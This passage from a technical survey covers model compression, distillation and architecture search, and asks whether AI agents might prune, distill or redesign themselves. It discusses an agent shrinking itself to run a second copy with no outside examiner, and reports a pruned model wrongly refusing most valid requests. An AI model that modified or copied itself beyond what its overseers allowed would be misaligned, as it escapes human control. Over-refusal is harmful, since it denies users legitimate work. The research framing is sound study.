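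The evidence on rare facts is mixed. Ning and colleagues found that knowledge about particular characters was more fragile than broad academic knowledge, especially after pruning. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite on PopQA, a set of factual questions grouped by how well known their subjects are. When 5% of a model's layers were removed, it lost about 19% of the obscure facts it had known, but 38% to 40% of the others. The pattern was less consistent on a second dataset.

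The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Ning and colleagues compared two separate tests, whereas Wu and colleagues compared groups of questions within one test. Also, a model gets few obscure questions right even before compression, and some of those correct answers may be easy guesses that a compressed model can still make. For now there is no good reason to assume that a compressed model always forgets rare facts first.

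Wu and colleagues also found that under mild compression, 22% to 35% of the PopQA answers that had been correct became wrong, even where overall accuracy changed little. The models often remained fairly confident in the new wrong answers. An agent that checked only its average score after such a change would not learn that it had lost some facts and gained others.

### Compressing a model for one job

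A model with a narrow job can lose many more of its parameters. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2026) pruned models that turn requests such as "dim the bedroom light to 50" into commands. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks called experts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. They removed 70% of the experts, cutting the model from 35 billion parameters to about 12.5 billion, and then trained it further on smart-home tasks. Its accuracy fell by 0.37 points, which was not statistically significant.

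Most of those experts wasted memory on a device that only controls a home, so removing them was shedding. The model may have lost much of its ability to write code or discuss history, but the smart-home tests could not detect that. The result also depended on the model's design, because the pruned model still used eight experts at a time and so had as much capacity at each step as before. Models without separate experts usually tolerated 10% pruning but deteriorated sharply at higher levels.

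Pruning made one of those ordinary models refuse far more of the requests that it should have carried out, a failure that could pass for caution. The refusal rate on these requests rose from 7.7% to 80.8% after Zhang and colleagues removed half of the model with one method. The pruned model also refused 99.9% of the requests that were actually impossible, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of those.

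### Lost abilities and hidden ones

A pruned model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge it needs. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on the same questions with and without a list of possible answers, before and after removing half of its weights. Pruning lowered the model's accuracy without a list by only 1.1 points in English, but by 21.3 points in Swahili. For 39% of the Swahili questions that the original model had answered correctly both ways, the pruned model could no longer produce the answer but could still pick it from the list.

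In such cases, the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the right answer had usually dropped to third or fourth in the model's ranking, and the model normally outputs the top-ranked token. When Wen and colleagues drew ten answers at random instead of taking the most likely one, the pruned model produced a correct answer to 56.3% of the questions, compared with 57.0% for the original. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the gap between the two models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

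The pruned model was less capable in practice, because ten attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which is correct. In Bengali and Telugu, even ten attempts recovered only about 12% of the answers that the pruned model had missed.

Models that reason at length can fail by never finishing. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, tested pruned models on mathematics problems that the original models had solved. When they pruned 60% of one model's weights instead of 50%, the share of attempts that ran out of space before reaching a final answer rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. The share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

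About 41% of the unfinished attempts at the higher level already contained the right answer, usually in about the first fifth of the text, after which the model repeated itself. Quadrupling the length limit made little difference to accuracy on a harder set of problems. Nguyen and colleagues had more success by adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal signals as it ran. This made the model stop more often and solve more problems without changing any weights. With 70% of the weights removed, though, the model's tendency to stop at the right place was much weaker.

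Removing whole layers can destroy an ability more thoroughly. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama and asked for the answers to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. For some layers, accuracy dropped substantially, even though they checked only the first token of the answer, so that long-winded or repetitive text could not cause errors. In a separate experiment, they removed several layers and retrained the model on the kind of mathematics problems used in the test. Its score recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, well short of the original model's 79.3%. Their main experiments assumed limited resources for retraining, so they do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

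Under the cost model, an agent should be more willing to give up an ability it can easily rebuild. An ability that returns with one example in the prompt is therefore fairly safe to lose, but arithmetic that stays damaged after retraining is not. An agent could protect itself against either loss by keeping a copy of its original weights, but it would have to notice the loss before it knew to restore them.

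### Coding agents that compress models

In the studies so far, people ran the compression methods, but *CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the job to six AI coding agents, built on Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each agent had to compress three language models under two storage limits, making 36 tasks in all. It had eight hours per task, one graphics processor, a collection of research papers and some sample data. It could choose any method, but it also had to write the code to run the compressed model.

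The smallest of the three models, Qwen3.8 27B, takes up about 50 GiB in its original form. Its tighter size limit of 8 GiB left about 2.5 bits per weight instead of 16. The other two models, each with about 120 billion parameters, had to fit into 48 or 32 GiB.

During the search, agents could ask for a score based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. After the deadline, the researchers tested each submission on new material. Each submission had to stay within the storage limit both on disk and while running, and pass a check for cheating. It also had to keep at least 80% of the original model's accuracy on 150 questions, 50 each from the math test GSM8K, a programming test and a trivia test. The agents did not know the 80% threshold.

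Of the 36 submissions, 29 passed, including all 18 at the looser limits. At the tighter limits, six failed the accuracy requirement and one ran out of time. For each task, the table compares the original model with the agent-made version that had the lowest perplexity and with a simple baseline that used the GPTQ method to store nearly all weights with the same number of bits.

| Model and storage limit | Original accuracy (%) | Lowest-perplexity agent version (%) | Simple baseline (%) |
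|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 120B, 48 GiB | 80.00 | 78.00 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, 48 GiB | 84.67 | 85.33 | 79.33 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 12 GiB | 74.00 | 76.67 | 46.00 |
| Nemotron-3.5 120B, 32 GiB | 80.00 | 76.67 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, 32 GiB | 84.67 | 78.67 | 6.00 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 8 GiB | 74.00 | 68.67 | 4.67 |

Across all six tasks, the selected agent versions averaged 77.33%, compared with 79.56% for the originals. That gap comes entirely from the tighter limits, where the selected versions averaged about 5 points less. At the looser limits, they did as well as the originals on these tests. With only 150 questions, differences of two or three points for a single model could easily be chance.

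The agents improved their models largely by making better use of the same space. Zhong and colleagues examined 24 revisions that barely changed a model's size, and 21 of them lowered its perplexity. Some improved the rounding, and others moved bits to parts of the network that needed them more. For example, Opus gave more precision to the later layers of Qwen3.5, while Kimi made room for more 4-bit weights in Qwen3.8 by storing less of the information used to scale them. This is close to following the resource balance principle.

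The compressed models that passed were all slower than the originals. Sonnet's 12 GiB version of Qwen3.8 produced about 17 tokens per second, compared with 61 for the original, because the computer had to unpack the compressed weights as it went. A version of similar size that engineers had already released produced about 75. The agents' reward did not include speed, but losing it was a form of erosion for any user who cared about it.

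### Why low perplexity did not guarantee correct answers

Perplexity depends on how much probability a model gives to each actual token in a text. For a text of N tokens it is:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σₙ log q(yₙ | hₙ))

Here yₙ is the nth token, hₙ is everything before it, and q is the probability the model assigns. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, and worse predictions give higher values.

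In CompressionBench, the compressed model had to predict text written by the original model, so at every step it started from a passage that contained none of its own mistakes. When it answers a question, it has to continue from whatever it has already written. One mistake can then lead to another, or to endless repetition, and a test based on another model's text won't reveal this.

Perplexity is also an average over many tokens, most of which do not decide whether an answer is right. Suppose a compressed model predicts as well as the original except at one token in 500, where the probability of the right token falls from nearly 1 to 0.01. Its perplexity rises by only about 0.9%, but a 300-token solution has about a 45% chance of containing at least one such token, and a mistake there could ruin the answer.

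In several cases, lower perplexity came with lower accuracy. While Opus was compressing Qwen3.8 to 8 GiB, further training improved the model's perplexity, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 72%. On the tighter Nemotron task, Kimi's version failed with 59% of the questions answered correctly, while MiniMax's passed with 75%, even though Kimi's had lower perplexity (2.051 compared with 2.084).

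*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes a pruning study in which removing 25% to 30% of a model's weights significantly worsened its performance on questions that require factual knowledge but hardly raised its perplexity.

### Compressing other models and compressing oneself

CompressionBench comes closer to self-modification than ordinary pruning does, because AI agents chose the methods and made the changes. But the agents modified other models, so their own abilities were not at stake. People told them to compress, set the storage limits, and chose both the reward and the final test, so the agents never had to decide whether a smaller model was worth having. We can infer very little from their compliance about whether an agent would choose to shrink itself.

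The results do bear on whether an agent could compress itself. Several of these agents reduced a model to about a sixth or a seventh of its size in eight hours and kept most of its measured accuracy. An agent with that skill, access to its own weights and a shortage of memory might well want to compress itself. It would probably do this for efficiency, which Omohundro expects self-improving systems to seek, and it could use the saved memory to run a second copy of itself.

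The failures are also relevant because an agent that compressed itself could damage itself by mistake. MiniMax and GLM both pruned models, ran their own tests and found serious losses. They tried alternatives, found none that solved the problem within the storage limit, and kept the pruned designs. Zhong and colleagues then rejected the results. An agent working on its own weights might have no outside examiner to reject a damaged version, and the damage could make it worse at finding and repairing its mistakes. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether a compressed model can still carry out compression tasks, which they note would be necessary for a further step toward self-improvement.

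## Distillation into smaller models

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate a trained network, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the teacher is left intact, unlike a network that is pruned. An agent that wanted to use fewer resources could distill itself into a smaller student and run the student in its place. In the experiments below, people chose the student, the training data and the loss, so the results apply to an agent that distills itself only by analogy.

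### What the student copies

A teacher's probabilities give a student more information than correct answers alone. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that if a teacher gives several classes a high probability for one image, the image probably lies near a boundary between them.

The teacher computes a score zₖ for each possible answer k and converts the scores into probabilities:

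pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities, and higher values bring them closer together. The student's probabilities qₖ come from its own scores in the same way. Training then adjusts the student to reduce the loss:

L = τ² Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. A higher temperature weakens the training signal by a factor of about τ², and multiplying by τ² makes up for this. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which set out the method in this form, also recommends a small extra term that rewards the student for predicting the correct answer.

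Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph of a wolf and gives "wolf" a probability of 0.88, "husky" 0.118 and "teapot" 0.002. A student gives them 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06. The student matches the teacher on the correct label, but its distillation loss is about 0.07 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03, the student's become 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17, and the loss rises to about 0.42. To reduce the loss, the student has to learn that this wolf looks much more like a husky than a teapot.

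### What a small student gives up

A student with too little capacity cannot match its teacher everywhere. Training reduces the average loss, so it tends to leave errors where they add least to that average. Suppose 95% of the training examples are mathematics and 5% are history. Cutting the loss on mathematics by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.095, while cutting the loss on history by 1.0 lowers it by only 0.05. If the student has capacity for only one of these improvements, it will get better at mathematics. If the data contain no history, the student can forget what it knows of the subject without increasing the loss.

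Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" because the training loss covers only the outputs that engineers chose to compare, on the examples they included.

The direction of the comparison also matters. The formula above is the forward KL divergence, and the reverse version swaps p and q. Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that the forward version pushes a student to cover everything its teacher might do, while the reverse version pushes it to settle on one option. For example, a teacher might solve a problem by either of two methods, with probability 0.499 each, and write nonsense with probability 0.002. A weak student might be able to imitate it in only two ways, by giving all three outputs a probability of one third, or by giving one method 0.98 and the other two outputs 0.01 each. The forward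 loss is 0.39 for the even spread and 1.61 for the single method, so it favors a student that writes nonsense a third of the time. The reverse loss is 1.44 for the even spread and 0.64 for the single method, so it favors a reliable student that has almost lost the second method.

In an early study, *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) deliberately traded language models' general ability for a specialty. They took about 7,000 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, had a large OpenAI model write 40 solutions to each, and kept the correct ones. They then trained FlanT5 models of four sizes to match the large model's probabilities. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on BigBench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, before and after this training.

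| Student's parameters | GSM8K (%) | BigBench Hard, answer only (%) | BigBench Hard, with written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |

Fu and colleagues think that small models have limited capacity, which specialization moves from general tasks to the target. That would make the loss shedding. But their students kept all their parameters, and some details fit erosion better. Written reasoning on BigBench Hard collapsed within the first 10,000 to 20,000 training examples, whereas mathematics improved gradually over many more. If the old ability had been making room for the new one, the loss should have been as gradual as the gain. The losses also don't follow model size closely,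 since the 3-billion-parameter model kept a smaller share of its answer-only score than either smaller model.

The format of the training data also caused a loss of ability. When Fu and colleagues trained a model only on questions without worked examples in the prompt, it gradually lost its ability to learn from such examples. Training with examples in the prompt improved its performance both with and without them, so at least one of the losses could be avoided without a larger model.

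### Student size and teacher strength

One might expect the best teacher to produce the best student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested this with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The following law fitted their results to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

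g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L_S and L_T are the cross-entropies of the student and the teacher, N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃ is the cross-entropy the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are fitted constants.

A better teacher lowers L_T, the first term, but raises g, because its outputs are harder for the student to match. Past a certain point, g rises by more than L_T falls, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy, and that the gap depends on both the student's size and how well it can learn. Some students did better than their teachers.

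*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for written reasoning. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or larger teachers. They did better with shorter, simpler reasoning, or with a mixture of long and short reasoning. A strong agent that wanted a very small copy of itself might therefore have to simplify its outputs first.

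Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always caught up with distillation given enough data and computing power. Distillation was more efficient only when data and computing power were below a threshold that rose with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. An agent considering a smaller copy of itself meets the second condition because it would be the teacher.

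### Models that learn from themselves

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines self-distillation as training in which the teacher is the same model as the student, an earlier version of it, or the same model with different input. The student is normally the same size as the teacher, so any ability it loses is not due to reduced capacity.

Even the simplest form of self-distillation can work well. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained them on those solutions without checking whether any were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from solving 42.4% of problems on a separate coding test to solving 55.3%. With five attempts at each hard problem, its success rate rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so it had not narrowed to a single approach.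 The researchers suggest that the training removed unlikely tokens where only one continuation was right, while leaving several options open where there was a real choice.

The two models with 30 billion parameters changed little on other tests, but smaller ones lost some abilities. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell commands. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on a mathematics competition, often because it wrote a block of code instead of a final number.

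Other methods give the teacher extra information. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher saw the question and an expert's answer, while the student saw only the question. The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on text the student had written. On medical questions, this raised the score of the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 43.7%, whereas ordinary training on the expert answers lowered it to 23.5%. Another model learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than ordinary training because the model was too weak to make good use of the expert's answer.

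Giving a model extra information while it writes its own training data can also make the resulting model much less capable. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 800 of the model's own correct mathematics answers. The first copy learned from answers the model wrote unaided, which averaged about 12,000 tokens. The second learned from answers it wrote after seeing the solution, which averaged about 2,000. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%, the first copy 51.0% and the second 20.2%.

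The guided answers contained far fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". Kim and colleagues argue that the second copy learned the confident style of someone who already knows the solution, and so lost the habit of noticing and correcting its mistakes. To test this, they penalized such words during reinforcement learning without self-distillation. Performance fell again, but by less.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested SDPO, a method in which the teacher sees a successful answer or feedback on an attempt. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry this way raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% but lowered its average score in biology, materials science, physics and tool use by 16.6 points. Reinforcement learning on the same questions raised the chemistry score to 68.9% and the average in the other subjects by 1.6 points. A large gain in chemistry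 therefore did not require losses elsewhere, which makes the losses under SDPO look mostly like erosion.

They also found that earlier reports of SDPO's success at coding were based on models trained and tested on the same problems. On new problems, SDPO lowered the scores of all three models they tested, by 0.5 to 9.9 points.

Kim and colleagues' pair of copies is the cleanest comparison, because the main difference was whether the model had seen the solution. Zhang and colleagues' models also learned from unaided answers, which may be why their reasoning mostly survived. Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher saw expert answers, yet it did little harm. Their student's answers on the medical questions became only about 9% shorter, so the student seems to have kept most of its usual reasoning. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on a simplified model of reasoning,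 in which a hint changes the teacher's probabilities only at the steps where the student goes wrong.

The range of training problems also matters. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on 128 problems or fewer, the model quickly scored well on them with answers up to eight times shorter. But the fewer problems it trained on, the more its performance dropped on unfamiliar ones.

The findings of Shenfeld and colleagues and Adhinarta and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because both teams trained models on chemistry and tool use from the same collections of questions. They used different models and tested for different losses, one team on general benchmarks and the other on neighboring subjects. Shenfeld's team mainly used the forward KL divergence, whereas SDPO uses the reverse. The reverse divergence could contribute to narrowing, and SDPO did leave models with fewer distinct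 solutions to each coding problem. But a toy experiment in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) suggests another cause. Its teacher learned from the student's own successes, so when two options were equally good, the one the student slightly preferred supplied more examples and eventually took over. None of the experiments separates these explanations.

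### Replacing oneself with a distilled copy

Distillation takes computation up front and saves it later, so it is worthwhile only if the agent has enough work ahead. Suppose an agent with 100 billion parameters trains a copy with 10 billion on 200 billion tokens. A common approximation is that running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes three times as many. Training the copy then takes 1.2 × 10²² operations, and running the original on the same tokens takes another 4 × 10²². The copy saves 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations on each later token, so the agent breaks even after about 290 billion tokens. If the agent had already stored its output probabilities for 200 billion tokens of past work, it would break even after about 67 billion, but the copy would learn only what that work included.

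This calculation assumes that the copy does the job equally well. The case for replacement is therefore strongest when the agent expects many similar tasks and can train the copy on a representative sample of them.

Keeping the teacher in storage makes the decision much less risky. At 16 bits per parameter, the teacher would take up about 200 gigabytes, and running it again would restore every lost ability at once. Using it to repair the smaller model may work less well. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that trains a model on a new skill and then distills the original model back into it on general prompts. The model recovered only part of what it had lost.

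Keeping the original model also helps an agent that copies itself repeatedly. Kim and colleagues found that a teacher fixed at the starting model did less damage than one slowly updated to follow the student, because each more confident student made the next updated teacher more confident. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that models trained on their own output can start to produce nonsense or repeat the same text.

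An agent that can restart its teacher in time effectively keeps the teacher's abilities, since it can use the small model for routine work and hold the large one in reserve. But the small model has to recognize when a task is beyond it, and distillation can weaken that ability. Wang notes that students do not automatically inherit a teacher's ability to estimate how reliable its answers are.

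## Architecture search that settles on smaller networks

Engineers who distill a model usually decide in advance how large the student will be. Neural architecture search leaves more of that decision to a program. The program proposes a network design, trains and tests it, scores it, and uses the scores so far to choose what to try next. After many rounds, it returns the best design. People still choose how designs are scored and set the search space, which is the range of designs the program may consider.

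The search program is separate from the networks it designs, and it usually trains each candidate from scratch, so no trained network loses an ability it once had. This makes the analogy with self-modification weaker here than for pruning.

### Scores that reward fast networks

*MnasNet* (2018) describes a search for image classifiers that run quickly on a phone. A controller, itself a neural network, proposed about 8,000 designs. The researchers trained each design briefly, timed it on a Pixel phone, and updated the controller to propose designs with a higher reward. The reward was:

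reward = accuracy × (latency / target)^(−0.07)

Latency is the time the network takes to process an image, and the target was 75 milliseconds. The exponent comes from a rule of thumb that doubling latency usually raises accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. Since 1.05 × 2^(−0.07) is about 1, doubling latency for a 5% relative gain in accuracy leaves the reward about the same, and a smaller gain lowers it.

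In one comparison, the researchers kept an older search space and changed only the reward. A search for accuracy alone had produced a network with 74.0% accuracy and a latency of 183 milliseconds. With latency in the reward, the search produced a network with 72.0% accuracy and a latency of 100 milliseconds. Putting these final figures into the formula gives:

- slower network: 0.740 × (183/75)^(−0.07) ≈ 0.695
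- faster network: 0.720 × (100/75)^(−0.07) ≈ 0.706

The faster network has the higher reward, and the slower one would have needed an accuracy of about 75.1% to match it. Giving up the two points of accuracy counts as shedding, because regaining them at the old latency would lower the reward.

However, a reward for speed need not reduce accuracy. When the researchers also let different parts of the network use different kinds of layer, the search found a design with 75.2% accuracy and a latency of 78 milliseconds. This design was more capable at the task than the 183-millisecond network, despite its smaller capacity of 3.9 million parameters, compared with 5.3 million.

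The form of the penalty determines whether the incentive to shrink ever stops. Under the formula above, a faster network always scores higher if its accuracy is unchanged, even when it is already below the latency target. The researchers also tried a version that penalized latency only above the target. In that version, a network that takes 40 milliseconds has no advantage over an equally accurate one that takes 75. An agent whose resource use was penalized this way would have a reason to shrink only until it fit its budget.

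### How differentiable search works

Testing designs one by one takes a lot of computation. Two earlier searches used 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days, where a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reduced this to a few GPU days by replacing the choice between operations with a blend of them, whose proportions ordinary training can adjust.

DARTS designs a small module called a cell, and copies of the cell make up the network. Inside the cell, each connection carries an operation. It might be a convolution, which applies learned filters to an image, or a skip connection, which passes the data through unchanged. During the search, every connection carries all the candidate operations at once, and its output for an input x is their weighted sum:

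output(x) = Σₒ pₒ o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

Each operation o has its own adjustable number αₒ, which determines its mixing weight pₒ. The search then works as follows:

1. Adjust the α values slightly to reduce the loss on validation data, which the filters do not train on.
2. Adjust the filters and other ordinary weights slightly to reduce the loss on training data.
3. Repeat these two steps many times, then keep the operations with the largest mixing weights and delete the others.
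4. Build a new network from the finished cell and train it from scratch.

Suppose a connection has two candidate operations, a convolution with α = 0.2 and a skip connection with α = 0.6, which gives them mixing weights of about 0.40 and 0.60. The search network uses both operations, but the finished cell keeps only the skip connection, so the final network can behave quite differently from the blend that the search was improving.

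### The collapse onto skip connections

In the first results, the best DARTS design had an error rate of only 2.76% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. But other researchers found that DARTS often filled its cells with skip connections, which have no parameters, even though its score did not reward small networks. A cell that consists mostly of skip connections can compute very little. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), which provides a collection of designs with known accuracies, reports that two versions of DARTS quickly settled on a cell with nothing but skip connections. That cell's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.30%, while the best design in the collection reached 94.37%.

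In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), Zela, Elsken and colleagues reproduced the failure in simplified search spaces. In one, each connection could be only a convolution or a skip connection, and DARTS selected skip connections almost everywhere. In another, the alternative to a convolution was an operation that replaced the data with random noise, and DARTS selected noise for five of the eight operations. The search network's validation error kept improving during these searches, so the failure could not be detected from that score.

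They concluded that DARTS had settled where the validation loss curved sharply as the α values changed. A small change in α can raise the loss a great deal there, and the last step of the search makes a large change when it replaces each blend with a single operation. Across 24 designs from one search space, this sharpness had a correlation of 0.867 with the final network's test error. One fix was to stop the search once the curvature had risen by more than a third within five passes through the data, and return to the earlier design. Another was to regularize the search network more strongly, for example by penalizing large weights, which kept the curvature low.

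Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) offer a competing explanation in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*. They argue that skip connections should have large mixing weights in a well-trained search network, and that it is a mistake to treat those weights as a measure of usefulness. A skip connection passes on a result that earlier connections have already combined and refined, whereas a single convolution produces a rougher one. The best blend therefore gives the skip connection more weight, even where the final network would do better with the convolution.

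To test this, they kept the trained search network and changed only the final selection. For each connection, they removed each operation in turn, kept the one whose removal lowered accuracy most, and briefly retrained the network before moving on. On NAS-Bench-201, this cut the error from 45.7% to 11.89%. When they left all the mixing weights equal throughout the search, the error fell further, to 6.20%, so in this case learning the weights made the result worse.

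There is also evidence against the curvature diagnosis. *DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the search favors skip connections because they make the rest of the search network easier to train. The researchers added a separate skip connection to every blend and gradually faded it out, so that the candidate skip connection no longer had this advantage. Accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 rose from 54.30% to 93.80%. In most of their searches the curvature still grew, yet the final networks were good, so high curvature does not always mean that a search has failed.

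The table gives test error rates on CIFAR-10 in the four simplified search spaces. The teams chose among repeated searches in different ways, so small differences between the repairs mean little.

| Operations available | Original DARTS (%) | Stronger regularization (%) | Selection by removal (%) | Added skip connection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected for each connection | 3.84 | 2.78 | 3.50 | 2.68 |
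| Convolution or skip | 4.85 | 3.31 | 2.79 | 2.63 |
| Convolution, skip or zero | 3.34 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 2.42 |
| Convolution or noise | 7.20 | 3.56 | 2.64 | 2.86 |

All three repairs reduced the error in every space, and restoring the convolutions helped. The researchers' goal was still an accurate network, so the collapse was a fault in the search rather than shedding.

A repaired search can also produce a larger network. Zela and colleagues ran DARTS on a task of matching points between two views of a scene. With unaltered training images, the search produced a design with 9.65 million parameters and a test error of 3.83. With the most strongly altered images, it produced one with 12.25 million parameters and a test error of 2.33, even though the search network's validation error was higher, at 7.45 compared with 4.49. An agent that redesigned itself by this method would need to test the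 finished design, since a design with a worse score during the search could perform better.

No fix has worked best on every benchmark. *confopt* (2025) ranks seven methods of this kind on nine benchmarks, and one method that came first on one benchmark came last on another.

### Searches for language models

Recent searches for language-model designs produce smaller or larger networks depending on the score, and a limit on latency can favor a larger one. *Nemotron-Flash* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary search, which makes small changes to good designs and replaces the oldest ones. Among designs that met a latency limit, the search looked for the lowest perplexity after a short training run. The winner had 837 million parameters. The researchers compared it with six simpler designs, widened or narrowed to run at about the same speed, which had between 601 million and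 889 million. The winner had the best accuracy, partly because its mix of operations was fast enough to allow more parameters at the same speed.

The choice of constraint also affects the shape of the network. In the same study, deep, narrow models usually did best for a given number of parameters, but shallower ones could do better for a given latency.

*DASH* (2026) also returns to differentiable search, using it to choose an attention operation, which determines how a model draws on earlier text, for each layer. It adjusts only the mixing values and freezes the other weights, so a search takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Freezing the weights should remove one suspected cause of the DARTS collapse, because no operation can be chosen for making the others easier to train. The method compares designs with similar budgets, so its results are not evidence that search tends to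 shrink networks.

Language-model agents now run some of these searches. In a task described in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), an agent may change almost anything in a training program, including the model's size. Its goal is to reach the lowest bits per byte after five minutes of training. Like perplexity, bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text. Size isn't part of the score, but very large models are at a disadvantage because they can process only a little text in five minutes. According to *AutoScientists* (2026), whose agents settled on a seven-layer model, 300 seconds of training leaves such a model underfit.

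In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra one starting program and nine different scores. For one score, an agent had to find the model with the fewest parameters that stayed below 1.05 bits per byte, a limit slightly worse than the starting model's result. The model also couldn't use more computation or memory than the starting program. The best search reduced the model from 50.33 million parameters to 13.20 million. In one approach, the agents stored a single block of layers and applied it eight times, with separate learned adjustments each time, which saves parameters without reducing the number of processing steps.

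The agents also made a model larger when that improved its score. Chen and colleagues took a design that a search had already cut to 14.09 million parameters and asked the agents for faster training instead. The new design had 17.56 million parameters and reached the required quality in 450 seconds, down from 570. When they asked for less computation per token, the size stayed at 14.09 million. A separate search for the best predictions produced a model of about the original size.

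### Why final size does not reveal the cause

A search may settle on a small network because the score favors one, as in the MnasNet search, or because the procedure is faulty, as in the DARTS collapse. One way to tell which is to vary the score and the search method separately. Chen and colleagues did this by asking agents for the smallest model under three different quality limits, using two search methods. One method improved a single design at a time, and the other kept up to four designs at once. The table gives the smallest model each method found, in millions of parameters.

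| Limit on bits per byte | One design at a time | Up to four designs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.02 | 26.48 | 23.59 |
| Below 1.05 | 18.94 | 19.66 |
| Below 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

Both methods found much smaller models when the researchers allowed worse predictions, so most of the shrinking followed from the limit they set. But in the last row, the first method also searched poorly. Its model had 0.69 million parameters and scored 2.00 bits per byte, while the second method found a model with only 0.46 million parameters that predicted better, at 1.50 bits per byte.

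A poor search can also leave a network larger than it needs to be for its score. With the limit at 1.05 and up to 100 experiments per search, the agents' smallest models ranged from 13.20 million to 33.03 million parameters, depending on the underlying language model and the search method.

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, say that language models often propose designs from a narrow set of patterns in their training data. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model's designs improved quickly and then stalled, but a conventional search starting from that point found better ones. An agent that redesigned itself might likewise settle on a familiar design, whether large or small, when a better one was available.

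A successful search can still choose a design that serves its user badly if the score covers too short a period. Chen and colleagues took six programs that agents had optimized to reach a set quality quickly in ten-minute training runs, and ran them for an hour. Several stayed ahead of the starting program for more than 40 minutes, but by the end all six were worse than it at predicting text. The researchers attribute this partly to learning rates, which control how much a model changes at each training step. In two of the programs, the learning rates had fallen to zero or near zero within half an hour, so the models could then improve little or not at all.

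## Learned optimizers and reinforcement learners that lose the ability to learn

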